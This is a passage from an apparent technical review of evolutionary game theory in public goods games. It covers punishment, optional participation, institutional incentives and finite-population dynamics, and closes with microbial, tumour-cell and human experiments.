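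With fines on cooperators, Fowler's punishers take over completely if they are common enough, however small α is. Without these fines, every mixture of punishers and cooperators with enough punishers is a rest point, and occasional defectors can gradually reduce the share of punishers. Fowler acknowledges that experiments show little punishment of non-punishers. De Silva and colleagues also call the evidence for it scarce, and the group model omits it.

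Their others-only version has groups of N, but contributing always lowers a player's own payoff, so a population without punishers returns to loners. They note that it closely resembles Fowler's system without his fines on cooperators. With N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, β = 1.2, γ = 1 and σ = 1, some starting points lead to a mixture of punishers and cooperators and others lead back to loners. The mixture resists defectors if more than 21 per cent of the population punishes. In finite populations, where chance can restart the cycle many times, punishers prevail most of the time. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found the same for the self-returning game in *Via Freedom to Coercion*.

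Pool punishment with an exit option also has two possible outcomes. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, pool punishers fine cooperators as well as defectors, and the population either becomes all punishers or oscillates periodically among cooperators, defectors and loners. When rewarders replace the loners, cooperators, defectors and rewarders still oscillate, but rare pool punishers can now invade because they receive rewards, and they eventually take over.

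### Institutional fines with the option to leave

An institution that fines defectors from a fixed budget avoids the second-order problem because no player has to volunteer to punish others. But if participation is compulsory, the population is still bistable over a wide range of budgets. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, works out every case for optional participation.

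Sasaki uses the others-only game and charges each participant an entrance fee of σ, while loners pay and earn nothing. Adding σ to all payoffs gives the earlier setting, in which loners earn σ. The institution spends a fixed budget of s per participant on fines or rewards, as in the compulsory schemes. The results for compulsory games hold with c in place of κ, so fines make the population bistable if s is between c/N and c. The table uses N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 0.5.

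| Budget per participant, s | Fines, compulsory | Fines, voluntary | Rewards, compulsory | Rewards, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Everyone defects | Everyone leaves | Everyone defects | Everyone leaves |
| 0.2 to 0.28 | Everyone defects or everyone contributes | Everyone contributes eventually | Stable mixture with up to 17% contributors | Everyone leaves |
| 0.28 to 1 | Everyone defects or everyone contributes | Everyone contributes eventually | Stable mixture with more than 17% contributors | The same mixture eventually |
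| Above 1 | Everyone contributes | Everyone contributes | Everyone contributes | Everyone contributes |

With s = 0.25, a compulsory game reaches full contribution only if more than 89 per cent contribute at the start. In the voluntary game, the starting composition does not matter in the long run. Loners earn more than defectors and replace them, so the population no longer gets stuck in defection. Neither defectors nor loners can invade full contribution, because a lone defector in a group of five loses 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to save 1, and a loner forgoes a net payoff of (r − 1)c − σ = 1.5. The population can otherwise come to rest only among loners, and small random disturbances can always move it away from there.

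This can take a long time if the budget is small. When most players are loners, most games have only two participants, and a defector paired with a contributor pays only 2s (0.5 here) to save 1. Defectors therefore spread while groups are small. A burst of participation must start with very few defectors for large groups to form before defectors become common.

When s exceeds c/2, contributors can do better than defectors even in pairs. A player who contributes avoids a fine of 2s if the partner contributes and s if the partner defects, so contributing is the better choice if the contributors' share of the participants exceeds (c − s)/s. Larger groups strengthen this advantage. At s = 0.6, a few newcomers are enough to take the population to full contribution if more than two thirds of them contribute. At s = 0.7, the required share falls to 43 per cent.

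Voluntary participation adds little to the effect of rewards. Rewards already produce a stable mixture of contributors and defectors when everyone must play, and joining that mixture is worthwhile only if the payoff before the entrance fee is at least as large as the fee. At s = 0.25, the compulsory mixture has 11 per cent contributors and a defector earns rcx = 0.34 before the fee of 0.5, so players leave. Leaving raises their payoff slightly but ends cooperation. With larger reward budgets, the mixture is worth joining, and voluntary participation leads to the same shares of contributors and defectors as compulsory participation.

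*The take it or leave it option allows small penalties* examined the advantage of fines earlier, and Sasaki's classification extends the analysis to all budgets. Both analyses depend on an institution that can collect the fee, turn away anyone who does not pay, and fine every defector who enters. Sasaki leaves open how such an institution would arise.

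## Finite populations, random switching and other learning rules

Under the replicator equation, a rare type with a below-average payoff always shrinks, and an absent type never appears. In a population of M players who sometimes copy less successful players, a newcomer with a lower payoff can take over by luck, and random switching can bring back a type that had died out. The payoff differences change only by corrections of order 1/M, but a newcomer's chance of taking over now depends on the differences at every stage of its spread.

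### Copying with errors

Sigmund and colleagues use a rule called pairwise comparison. A randomly chosen player i looks at another player j and adopts j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[s(Pᵢ − Pⱼ)]).

Here s is the imitation strength, not the institution's budget as in the earlier section. If s is zero, player i switches with probability 50 per cent whatever the payoffs. If j earns more and s times the payoff difference is 1, player i switches with probability 73 per cent. As s grows, players nearly always keep or adopt the strategy with the higher payoff.

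Suppose that a single mutant appears in a population of another type. Let D(l) be the mutants' payoff minus the residents' when there are l mutants. The number of mutants can change only when a player of one type looks at a player of the other, and both directions are equally likely to come up. The chance of losing a mutant, divided by the chance of gaining one, is therefore exp[−sD(l)]. If φ_l is the probability that l mutants eventually take over, it follows that

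φ_(l+1) − φ_l = exp[−sD(l)] · (φ_l − φ_(l−1)).

These increments must add up to one, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_M = 1. Solving for φ_1, the chance that a single mutant takes over, gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[−s(D(1) + D(2) + … + D(q))]),

where the sum runs over q from 1 to M − 1. The invasion test of the replicator equation reads only the start of this path. Here a long stretch of negative differences anywhere early on makes one of the exponentials huge and ρ tiny, while a short one may hardly matter.

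In the linear game with N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and M = 100, cooperators earn 0.42 less than defectors whatever the mix of strategies (κ = 0.4 plus a finite-population correction). With s = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.06 per cent, and a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 4.2 per cent. If payoffs didn't matter, either would succeed with probability 1/M, or 1 per cent, since all M players are equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone ends up copying. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, made 1/M the benchmark, and selection favours a newcomer whose chance of taking over is higher.

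### The weak-selection test

When s is small, the formula for ρ simplifies to

ρ ≈ 1/M + (s/M²) · Σ (M − l)D(l).

The weight M − l arises because D(l) is part of every partial sum from q = l onwards. In a large population D(l) becomes the gain function g(x) with x = l/M, and the sum becomes M² times the integral of (1 − x)g(x). Integrating g term by term gives each gain d_k the weight (N − k)/[N(N + 1)], so

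ρ ≈ 1/M + s · Σ (N − k)d_k / [N(N + 1)].

A mutant therefore does better than chance if the sum of (N − k)d_k is positive. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) states this condition for any two-strategy game in groups and shows that it holds for a wide class of copying and birth–death processes. The weights fall from N for the first gain to 1 for the last because most mutant lines die out early and so spend more time at low numbers than at high ones.

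For N = 2 the condition is 2d_0 + d_1 > 0. The gain function of a two-player game is (1 − x)d_0 + xd_1, which equals (2d_0 + d_1)/3 at x = 1/3. A mutant is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral one if it would earn more than the residents when a third of the population had its strategy. In a bistable two-player game, this one-third rule is satisfied exactly when the unstable point lies below one third.

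The one-third limit doesn't generally hold for larger groups. If the good appears only when all N members contribute, the unstable point is at (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the sum is positive if c/b is below 2/[N(N + 1)]. The unstable point can then be as high as {2/[N(N + 1)]}^(1/(N−1)), which is 41 per cent for groups of three and 51 per cent for groups of five. *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* derives the same expression for reciprocators trying to replace defectors in a repeated game.

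The two tests can give very different results in the threshold game with five players and three required contributors. The gains from contributing are −c, −c, b − c, −c and −c when 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the other players contribute. Under the replicator equation, a small share of contributors shrinks at rate c, however small c is. But the weighted sum of the gains is 3b − 15c, so a single contributor is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population if c/b is below 1/5. For M = 100, the exact limit is 0.192. The next table extends the comparison to other thresholds.

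| Contributors needed | Rare contributors under the replicator equation | A single contributor beats chance if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread if c/b < 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Shrink | 4/15 |
| 3 | Shrink | 1/5 |
| 4 | Shrink | 2/15 |
| 5 | Shrink | 1/15 |

The first row shows the opposite disagreement. With one volunteer needed and c/b = 0.5, contributors spread when rare but take over the population less often than a neutral type would. To take over, they must pass through compositions where nearly every group already has a volunteer.

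The pattern in the last column has a simple source. In terms of the benefit B(j) from j contributors, with B(0) = 0, the weighted sum is

B(1) + B(2) + … + B(N) − cN(N + 1)/2,

so the test depends on the average benefit over all possible numbers of contributors. A high threshold leaves fewer numbers at which the good exists. De Jaegher's high thresholds make contributors easier to keep once they are common, but they make a takeover from a single contributor less likely.

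A strategy that beats chance under weak selection may do so only slightly. With b = 1, c = 0.1, s = 0.01 and M = 100, the contributor in the three-of-five game takes over with probability 1.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The advantage may also disappear as s grows and players copy more accurately. *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale, 2013) proves that as s grows, a mutant's chance of taking over can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a single peak and then fall. A newcomer that beats chance under weak selection may therefore fail under strong selection, but one that is certain to win under strong selection never does worse than chance under weaker selection.

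The one-third rule holds exactly for peer punishers against defectors, because the difference between their payoffs is linear in the punishers' share for any group size. A lone punisher among defectors is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if the threshold share of punishers is below one third. With the parameters of the invasion table the threshold is 57 per cent, so the punisher fails the test. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert and colleagues use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3. These values give a threshold of 31 per cent, so the punisher just passes.

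### Long-run shares when switching is rare

To find which strategies prevail in the long run, modellers let players occasionally switch to a random strategy instead of copying someone. The probability of such a switch is μ, which is unrelated to the reputation parameter used earlier. If μ is small enough, each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform, and it jumps between uniform states at rates proportional to the new strategy's probability of taking over. A strategy's long-run share is the fraction of time that the population spends in the state where everyone plays it.

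The voluntary game in *Via Freedom to Coercion* has the parameters just given, with M = 100 and a loner payoff of σ = 1. Players there copy others with a probability that rises linearly with payoff. For a single newcomer, the main chances of takeover are

- a loner among defectors: 25 per cent;
- a defector among cooperators: 8 per cent;
- a cooperator or a punisher among loners: 7 per cent each;
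- a punisher among cooperators, or a cooperator among punishers: 1 per cent each.

The remaining chances are close to zero. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Defectors lose 0.25 of their time share and gain 0.08 of the cooperators' share, so their share is 0.32 times the cooperators'. By the same argument, the loners' share is 0.57 times the cooperators' and the punishers' is about 5 times. Scaled to add up to one, these shares match almost exactly the reported 72 per cent punishers, 14 per cent cooperators, 9 per cent loners and 5 per cent defectors.

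Punishers have a large share because the population leaves their state slowly, not because they are especially good at taking over. Only cooperators can replace them, and because there is nobody to fine, a lone cooperator has only the neutral 1 per cent chance of doing so.

If participation is compulsory, the same parameters give 100 per cent defectors. Defectors still replace cooperators, who still sometimes replace punishers, but there are no loners to replace the defectors. Without punishers, the voluntary game gives 48 per cent loners, 39 per cent cooperators and 13 per cent defectors. The paper also models punishers who fine loners as harshly as defectors. A lone punisher among loners has to pay for four fines, and its chance of taking over drops from 7 to 0.5 per cent. The punishers' long-run share falls to 40 per cent.

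### Perfect copying and the 1/M step

The calculation becomes simpler still if players always copy whoever earns more. A newcomer that earns more than the residents at every step then always takes over, and one that earns less at any step always fails. Sigmund and colleagues work out the long-run shares for this limit in the others-only game, but the result depends only on the ranking of payoffs.

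Defectors replace cooperators with probability 1, and loners replace defectors with probability 1. A single cooperator among loners finds no partner and earns σ, the same as the loners, so the next change is equally likely to remove it or to add a second cooperator. If a second one appears, both earn more than the loners and take over. Cooperators therefore replace loners with probability one half, and so do punishers.

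A single punisher among cooperators, or a single cooperator among punishers, takes over the population with probability 1/M. In a mixture of the two, each change is equally likely to add or remove one punisher, so the expected number of punishers stays constant. A process that starts with one punisher and ends with either none or M must therefore have probability 1/M of ending with M.

Balancing the flows as before gives cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers long-run shares in the proportions

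2 : 2 : 2 : M + 2,

each divided by M + 8. Punishers have 94 per cent of the total for M = 100 and 99 per cent for M = 1,000. The fine, its cost and the return on contributions don't appear, provided that they leave the ranking of payoffs unchanged. In a compulsory game, defectors again have the whole share.

The 1/M step also explains why pool punishment does worse without fines on cooperators. Pool punishers pay their fee even when there are no defectors, so cooperators replace them with probability 1, and the shares become 2 : 2 : 2 : 1. If the fund also fines cooperators, no other type can replace the pool punishers, and they take over the whole population. When peer and pool punishers compete in the same voluntary population with M = 100, peer punishers make up 95 per cent of it if cooperators are not fined, and pool punishers make up all of it if they are. Fines on cooperators make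 no difference to peer punishers, because they impose these fines only when a defector is present, and with rare switching the population almost never contains cooperators, defectors and peer punishers at the same time.

The method requires switching to be very rare. Neutral drift between cooperators and punishers takes on the order of M² updates, so μ should be well below 1/M², which is 1 in 10,000 for M = 100. However, Hauert and colleagues found that simulations still agree with the method when μ is around 1/M.

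### How the ranking depends on imitation strength

The strategies can rank in opposite ways in the limits of weak selection and perfect copying. The table applies the pairwise-comparison formula to the compulsory game with punishers, using M = 100 and the parameters above.

| Imitation strength s | Chance that a lone punisher replaces defectors | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
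| 0 | 1% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 5% | 72% | 23% |
| 1 | About 2 in a trillion | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With s = 0.01, punishers are the most common type and defectors the least common, by a small margin. By s = 1, the whole population consists of defectors. To spread, rare punishers have to pass through population compositions where they earn less than defectors, and accurate copying makes those compositions a barrier. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, point out that punishers eventually cross this barrier by chance, but it can take so long that there is no punishment most of the time.

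Wu, García and colleagues (2013) found in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that such reversals are common. In randomly generated two-player games, the ranking of strategies often changes with the strength of selection, and almost always does when there are eight or more strategies. A result derived for weak selection is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people reliably copy more successful players.

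### Returns that depend on the number of contributors

With only two types, the ratio of the two takeover chances gives the long-run odds of cooperators against defectors, which are exp[s(D(1) + … + D(M − 1))]. Cooperators are therefore more common at every imitation strength if the unweighted sum of payoff differences is positive. In a large population, this means that the sum of the gains d_0 to d_(N−1) is positive.

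*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* uses this sum for a game in which the multiplication factor r(j) can be any function of the number of contributors j. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) had considered a factor that changes linearly with j. The 2026 study finds that cooperators are more common than defectors if

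r(N) > N(M − 1)/(M − N),

which is 5.21 for M = 100 and N = 5. Only the return in a group of N contributors matters, and the returns in all other groups drop out.

Adding the gains d_k = B(k + 1) − B(k) − c cancels the intermediate benefits and leaves B(N) − Nc, or c[r(N) − N]. The sum therefore depends on r(j) only through r(N). Simulations with a linear, a curved and a stepwise r(j) gave nearly the same share of cooperators whenever r(N) was the same.

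The result concerns which type is more common in the long run. Whether a single cooperator is more likely than chance to take over the population is a separate test, which gives the gains unequal weights, so they don't telescope. It requires the average of r(j), weighted by j, to exceed N. Suppose N = 5 and r(j) rises linearly from 3 for one contributor to r(5) for a full group. In a large population, cooperators are more common than defectors once r(5) exceeds 5, but a single cooperator is more likely than chance to take over only once r(5) exceeds 6. Between 5 and 6, a single cooperator and a single defector are both less likely than chance to take over, and the defector is the less likely of the two.

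The study finds that, with peer punishers in the population, two returns matter under weak selection: those in a group of N cooperators and in a group of N punishers. A high return in all-punisher groups can make up for a high cost of fining. If the two returns are equal, punishers are more common than cooperators whenever the fine exceeds its cost, because fining then reduces defectors' payoffs more than punishers' over the whole path. The table above shows how quickly that conclusion fails as copying becomes more accurate. The study leaves stronger selection for later work.

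### Frequent switching

People switch strategies at random far more often than genes mutate. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) note that about a fifth of players cooperate in compulsory laboratory games without punishment, although defecting always pays more. They conclude that random switching rates above 10 per cent are reasonable. They then add punishers to the compulsory game and simulate it at all rates from nearly zero to one, with players always copying those who are better paid.

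When switching is rare, defectors still take over. When half of all changes are random, every type makes up at least a sixth of the population on average, so a defector can expect fines of at least 4 × 1/6 = 0.67, more than the κ = 0.4 that it saves, and cooperators earn the most of the three types. In a large population, copying and random switching then balance at about 58 per cent cooperators, 24 per cent punishers and 18 per cent defectors. For switching rates of around a fifth, Traulsen and colleagues find two stable compositions, one with mostly cooperators and the other with mostly defectors, and chance can move the population between them.

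Punishers thus sustain cooperation without ever being common, and second-order free riders can't eliminate them because random switching keeps reintroducing them. The option to stay out is decisive when switching is rare but hardly matters when it is frequent. Without punishers, frequent switching doesn't help cooperation much, since defectors remain more common than cooperators at every switching rate.

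### Biased switching

These models assume that a player who experiments is equally likely to try any strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, drop this assumption and find that reasonable alternatives reduce cooperation, both in a public goods game with punishment and in a repeated two-player game with reciprocity.

The perfect-copying chain illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose that a loner can switch to cooperating or defecting but not directly to punishing, perhaps because people learn to enforce a rule only after following it. Punishers can then arise only from cooperators, with probability 1/M, and they disappear at the same rate. Balancing the flows gives 40 per cent loners and 20 per cent each of cooperators, defectors and punishers, for any population size. In a population of 100, removing the direct route from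 loner to punisher reduces the share of punishers from 94 to 20 per cent.

### Punishment aimed at contributors

The four usual types are only a few of the possible strategies. A player can contribute, defect or stay out, and can choose separately whether to punish contributors, defectors and loners, which makes 3 × 8 = 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak (2011) allowed all 24. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, they found that punishment then no longer increases cooperation, and that selection favours substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions.

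Adding one antisocial type to the perfect-copying chain, a defector who fines anyone who stays out, is enough to show how this can happen. Among ordinary defectors, there are no loners to fine, so the two types earn the same and replace each other with probability 1/M. Among cooperators, the new type does as well as any other defector and takes over. But a single loner who enters a population of the new type pays four fines and fails to spread, so the population can no longer leave defection through loners. A population of the new type can therefore last as long as a population of punishers can. For M = 100, punishers and the new defectors each have about 49 per cent of the long-run total. Without the new type, punishers had 94 per cent.

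García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue from such cases that modellers should include every strategy of the same complexity, even those that look implausible, and let the dynamics determine which ones matter. Strategies that end up rare can still change where the population goes. One concern is that random switching then introduces behaviour that hardly anyone would try as often as any other. To address this, the paper proposes basing the assumptions on established empirical facts. Cooperation is still possible with the larger set. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, find that coordinated punishment can emerge when all strategies are allowed, although antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long it lasts.

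### When staying out helps

Loners help only if they can replace defectors and a few contributors can then replace the loners. In the perfect-copying chain, the population never leaves defection if σ falls below zero. It never leaves the loner state if the good needs at least three contributors, because two cooperators among loners each lose their contribution. Mathew and Boyd (2009) similarly argued that optional participation does not generally lead punishers to succeed, and that their success depends on special assumptions about payoffs, including how free-riding compares with opting out and whether there are economies of scale.

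*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* simulates a population divided into competing groups, which isn't well mixed. Over 100 runs, voluntary participation raised long-run cooperation in groups of 80 to 120 only when the outside payoff was between about 0.8 and 1.0, and it lowered cooperation in small groups.

Loners in the standard model also have no effect on those who take part. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) questions this with two examples. Patients who choose private care make public hospitals less crowded, and an expert who quits a knowledge-sharing group leaves it with less knowledge. Such effects change what participants earn as others leave, so they can help or hinder the contributors' return.

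### Imitating the better and replying best

In a very large population without random switching, the pairwise-comparison rule has its own version of the replicator equation, which Sigmund and colleagues give as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ tanh[s(Pᵢ − Pⱼ)/2].

Tanh is nearly proportional to its argument when the argument is small and approaches 1 or −1 when it is large. For weak imitation, the equation therefore reduces to the replicator equation. For very strong imitation, only the sign of each payoff difference matters. This gives the "imitate the better" rule, under which a type grows at a rate equal to the share of the population that earns less than it does minus the share that earns more. Under the best-reply rule, players who reconsider switch to whichever strategy currently earns the most, even if nobody uses it.

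All three rules use the same payoff ranking, and with two types they move the population in the same direction. With cooperators, defectors and punishers, their outcomes can differ. For example, with the invasion-table parameters, suppose defectors replace 1 per cent of each type in the population of 60 per cent punishers and 40 per cent cooperators. Under the replicator equation, the defectors die out and the punishers' share falls by half a percentage point.

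Under "imitate the better", the size of a payoff gap does not affect how fast players switch. Cooperators earn more than punishers as long as any defector exists, so punishers switch to cooperating at full speed even when defectors are only 1 per cent of the population and fining them barely lowers a punisher's payoff. If each player reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the punishers' share falls to 35 per cent within about one unit, by which time the defectors' share has fallen only to 0.4 per cent. Defectors now earn the most, and they are in the majority after about 6.6 units.

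Best-reply dynamics are faster still. Punishing is never the best reply when there are defectors, so the punishers' share shrinks by 63 per cent in each unit of time. After half a unit it falls below 35 per cent and defecting becomes the best reply. Defectors have a majority after 1.2 units.

The line of rest points between cooperators and punishers, which slowly wears down under the replicator equation, thus gives no protection under either of these rules. From every start with all three types, the population ends in defection. Traulsen and colleagues likewise find that the defectors' corner is the only stable point when players always copy those who are better paid and never experiment. The result depends on players noticing arbitrarily small payoff differences. For any finite s, tanh is again proportional to the payoff gap once defectors are rare enough, so a small enough influx does only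 a little damage, as it does under the replicator equation.

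## Experiments on payoffs and changes in strategy frequency

Experimenters have tested the theory in cell cultures, where payoff is growth, and in groups of students who play for money. When two strains of a microbe grow exponentially, the replicator equation follows mathematically from their growth rates, so experiments can only test whether those rates depend on the mix of strains as a public goods game requires. It is uncertain whether the equation holds for people, because players may not copy those who earn more.

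### Yeast that share digested sugar

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose, but must first split it into glucose and fructose with the enzyme invertase, which works near the cell wall. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) treated this as a public goods game. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, which describes their experiment, explains that a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the simple sugars it releases. The rest diffuses away and feeds other cells. Making invertase places a metabolic burden on the cell. Gore and colleagues created strains that make none and let them compete with producers. In most cases, producers and non-producers converged to a stable mixture, and each could invade the other when rare. The outcome changed with the size of the metabolic burden and the amount of glucose in the medium.

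Gore and colleagues attributed the mixture of producers and non-producers to nonlinear returns, since each extra unit of sugar adds less growth. In an invented example, suppose each producer keeps 1 per cent of the sugar it makes and shares the rest, and producing reduces its growth by 0.02. Sugar and growth are scaled so that both equal 1 when every cell produces, before that reduction. If f is the producers' share, a producer has 0.01 + 0.99f units of sugar and a non-producer has 0.99f. If growth were proportional to sugar, producers would grow more slowly by 0.01 at every f and would die out. If growth instead rises with the square root of sugar, a rare producer gains 0.1 from the sugar it keeps and loses 0.02 by producing. A rare non-producer among producers loses only 0.005 by having less sugar and avoids the 0.02 loss. Each type can therefore invade the other, and the stable mixture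 has about 6 per cent producers.

In this example, halving the cost or doubling the fraction of sugar that a producer keeps raises the producers' share to about 25 per cent. Adding glucose to the medium lowers their share, and a supply of 0.06 units eliminates them. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024) reports how keeping more sugar affects real yeast.

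The example is oversimplified in that average growth is highest when every cell produces. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found through experiments and modelling that a yeast population can do best with some non-producers in it.

Whether wild yeast play this game is less clear. MacLean and colleagues state that wild strains vary in their ability to make invertase, but Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 wild strains they examined made it. Three strains from sucrose-rich nectar had extra copies of the gene, which suggests that yeast adapt to the local supply of sucrose. The laboratory result shows that two strains can coexist because of their payoffs, but not that this explains any variation in nature.

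### Bacteria that lose in every group

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built a public goods game out of two strains of *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a signalling molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in both producers and non-producers. In each of 21 runs, the team mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers, diluted each mixture a hundredfold into medium with the antibiotic, and let it grow for 12 to 13 hours.

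The producers' share never rose in the mixed cultures, but cultures that began with more producers grew much larger. The correlation between the initial share of producers and the final size was 0.988. When the team pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, the producers' share of the pool was 10.5 percentage points higher than at the start, on average over 19 trials.

This is Simpson's paradox, and an equation that George Price published in 1970 accounts for it. If group i starts with a share pᵢ of producers, changes by Δpᵢ and grows by a factor wᵢ, the change in the overall share is Δp, where

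⟨w⟩Δp = cov(w, p) + ⟨wᵢΔpᵢ⟩.

The angle brackets are averages over groups of equal initial size, and cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more producers grow more. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the equation with three groups that start with 75, 50 and 25 per cent producers and grow by factors of 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The producer share falls by 5 percentage points in each group. The covariance is 0.25 and the second term is −0.15, so the overall producer share rises by 0.10/3, from 50 to 53.3 per cent.

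Applied to the linear game, the same equation splits the replicator equation into two parts. In random groups of N, the producers' share varies from group to group with variance x(1 − x)/N. A group's average payoff is (r − 1)c times its share of producers, so differences between groups raise x at the rate

(r − 1)c · x(1 − x)/N.

Within groups, producers earn c less than non-producers, which lowers x at the rate c(1 − 1/N)·x(1 − x). Adding the between-group term gives −κx(1 − x), as before. Smaller groups help producers because random sampling makes the share of producers vary more between small groups than between large ones.

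Chuang and colleagues tested this effect of group size. They diluted a mixture so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few founding cells, grew the wells in the antibiotic, pooled them, and diluted the pool again. With an average of two to three founders per well, the producers' share rose from 10 to more than 95 per cent in five rounds. With many founders per well, the wells' compositions were too similar for producers to gain. The well-mixed model assumes random groups, so this part of the experiment tests it fairly directly.

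The producers also made a green fluorescent protein, which let the researchers count them. Chuang and colleagues attribute the producers' slower growth to making both this protein and the public good, so the measured cost includes that of the fluorescent protein.

### Tumour cells that share a growth factor

Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, used two lines of cells from pancreatic tumours in mice. One line makes insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), a protein that stimulates growth and diffuses to neighbouring cells. The other lacks the gene for it. When each line was grown alone, the non-producers multiplied more slowly than the producers, but they outgrew the producers when the medium contained enough IGF-II, so making the protein in itself slows growth. The non-producers' growth rose with IGF-II concentration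 along a sigmoid curve.

Archetti and colleagues then seeded mixtures at different ratios and measured the change in the producers' share after five days, and also over longer periods. They varied the amount of blood serum in the medium. Serum supplies growth factors of its own, so more of it makes a cell's own IGF-II less valuable and raises the ratio of cost to benefit. The producers' share changed as follows:

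- At 10 per cent serum, the usual amount for these cells, it fell rapidly.
- At intermediate amounts, the two lines coexisted, unless the culture started with few producers, which then died out.
- At low amounts, it rose, although the non-producers did not disappear completely.

A sigmoid benefit produces this pattern, with an unstable point below a stable mixture. In one example from Archetti and colleagues, groups have ten cells, the benefit curve is steepest at 20 per cent producers, and the cost is 0.2 times the maximum benefit. The unstable point is then at about 5 per cent producers and the stable mixture at 31 per cent. At a cost of 0.1, the stable mixture rises to 42 per cent producers, and above 0.30 there is no stable mixture. In the cultures, too, the producers' share in the stable mixture fell as serum increased, and the initial share they needed to reach it rose. Adding pure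 IGF-II had much the same effect as adding serum, which makes it less likely that another ingredient of the serum was responsible. Mixed cultures grew fastest at an intermediate share of producers, as the model implies.

The agreement is only in the direction of each change, because the illustrated shares were not estimates for these cells. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* (2019) points out that the original study did not fit the model to the data statistically and that nobody had measured how many cells share the growth factor. It reproduces the same growth patterns with a model of growing populations, but has to try different neighbourhood sizes to do so. *Share, but unequally* explains the same experiments differently, concluding that a stable mixture requires producers to receive more of the growth factor than non-producers,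 whereas Archetti and colleagues' model gives producers no privileged access. The measured shares alone are therefore not enough to identify the payoffs that produced them.

### Students who could stay out

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the loner cycle with 280 students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer drew six players from each group. They could stay out and receive €1.25 or join the game, and those who joined decided whether to contribute €1.25. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided them among those who had joined. A screen showed everyone's decisions and payoffs without names.

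For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions, with mostly loners in six groups, mostly cooperators in eight and mostly defectors in six. In round eight, the players' most common real choice was the one theory predicts, which is to cooperate after seeing mostly loners, defect after mostly cooperators and stay out after mostly defectors. In the next 50 rounds, the screen showed real decisions, and the predicted strategy replaced the most common one significantly more often than the other strategy did.

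The next table compares the theory with the measured averages. For groups of six with r = 3.6 and σ = c, the rest point has 42 per cent loners, and 38 per cent of participants cooperate.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Loners' payoff | €1.25 | €1.25 |
| Cooperators' payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defectors' payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |

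All the measured shares are within ten percentage points of the predictions, but every measured quantity except the cooperators' payoff differs from its prediction by a statistically significant amount. Students joined more often than the theory implies, and defectors did better than loners, possibly because there were fewer defectors than at the rest point.

The staged start rules out the explanation that players simply copied whatever was common, because they did the opposite of the invented majority. It does not show that they copied successful players, though. A student who saw seven rounds full of defectors could work out without copying anyone that €1.25 for certain was the better choice. The replicator equation, "imitate the better" and best reply all give the same order of strategies, so the experiment, which tests that order, cannot distinguish between them.

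Later in the session, the shares averaged over all groups were nearly constant, with 32 per cent loners, 30 per cent cooperators and 38 per cent defectors in rounds 21 to 35, and 32, 29 and 39 per cent in rounds 36 to 50. This could happen if the groups were cycling out of step, or if they had settled near the rest point with some random switching. To make the cycles visible, Semmann and colleagues lined up the groups at the round in which a given strategy first reached its peak. A share must fall after its own peak, so only the strategy that rose next was informative, and it was the predicted one in each case.

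### Punishment among strangers

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had students play in groups of four for six rounds without punishment and six with it. Each player received 20 money units per round and could contribute any number of them. In the rounds with punishment, a player could give up one unit to take three from another member. No two players were grouped together twice, so a punisher could not expect to profit from the punished player's later contributions. Contributions fell from round to round without punishment and rose with it.

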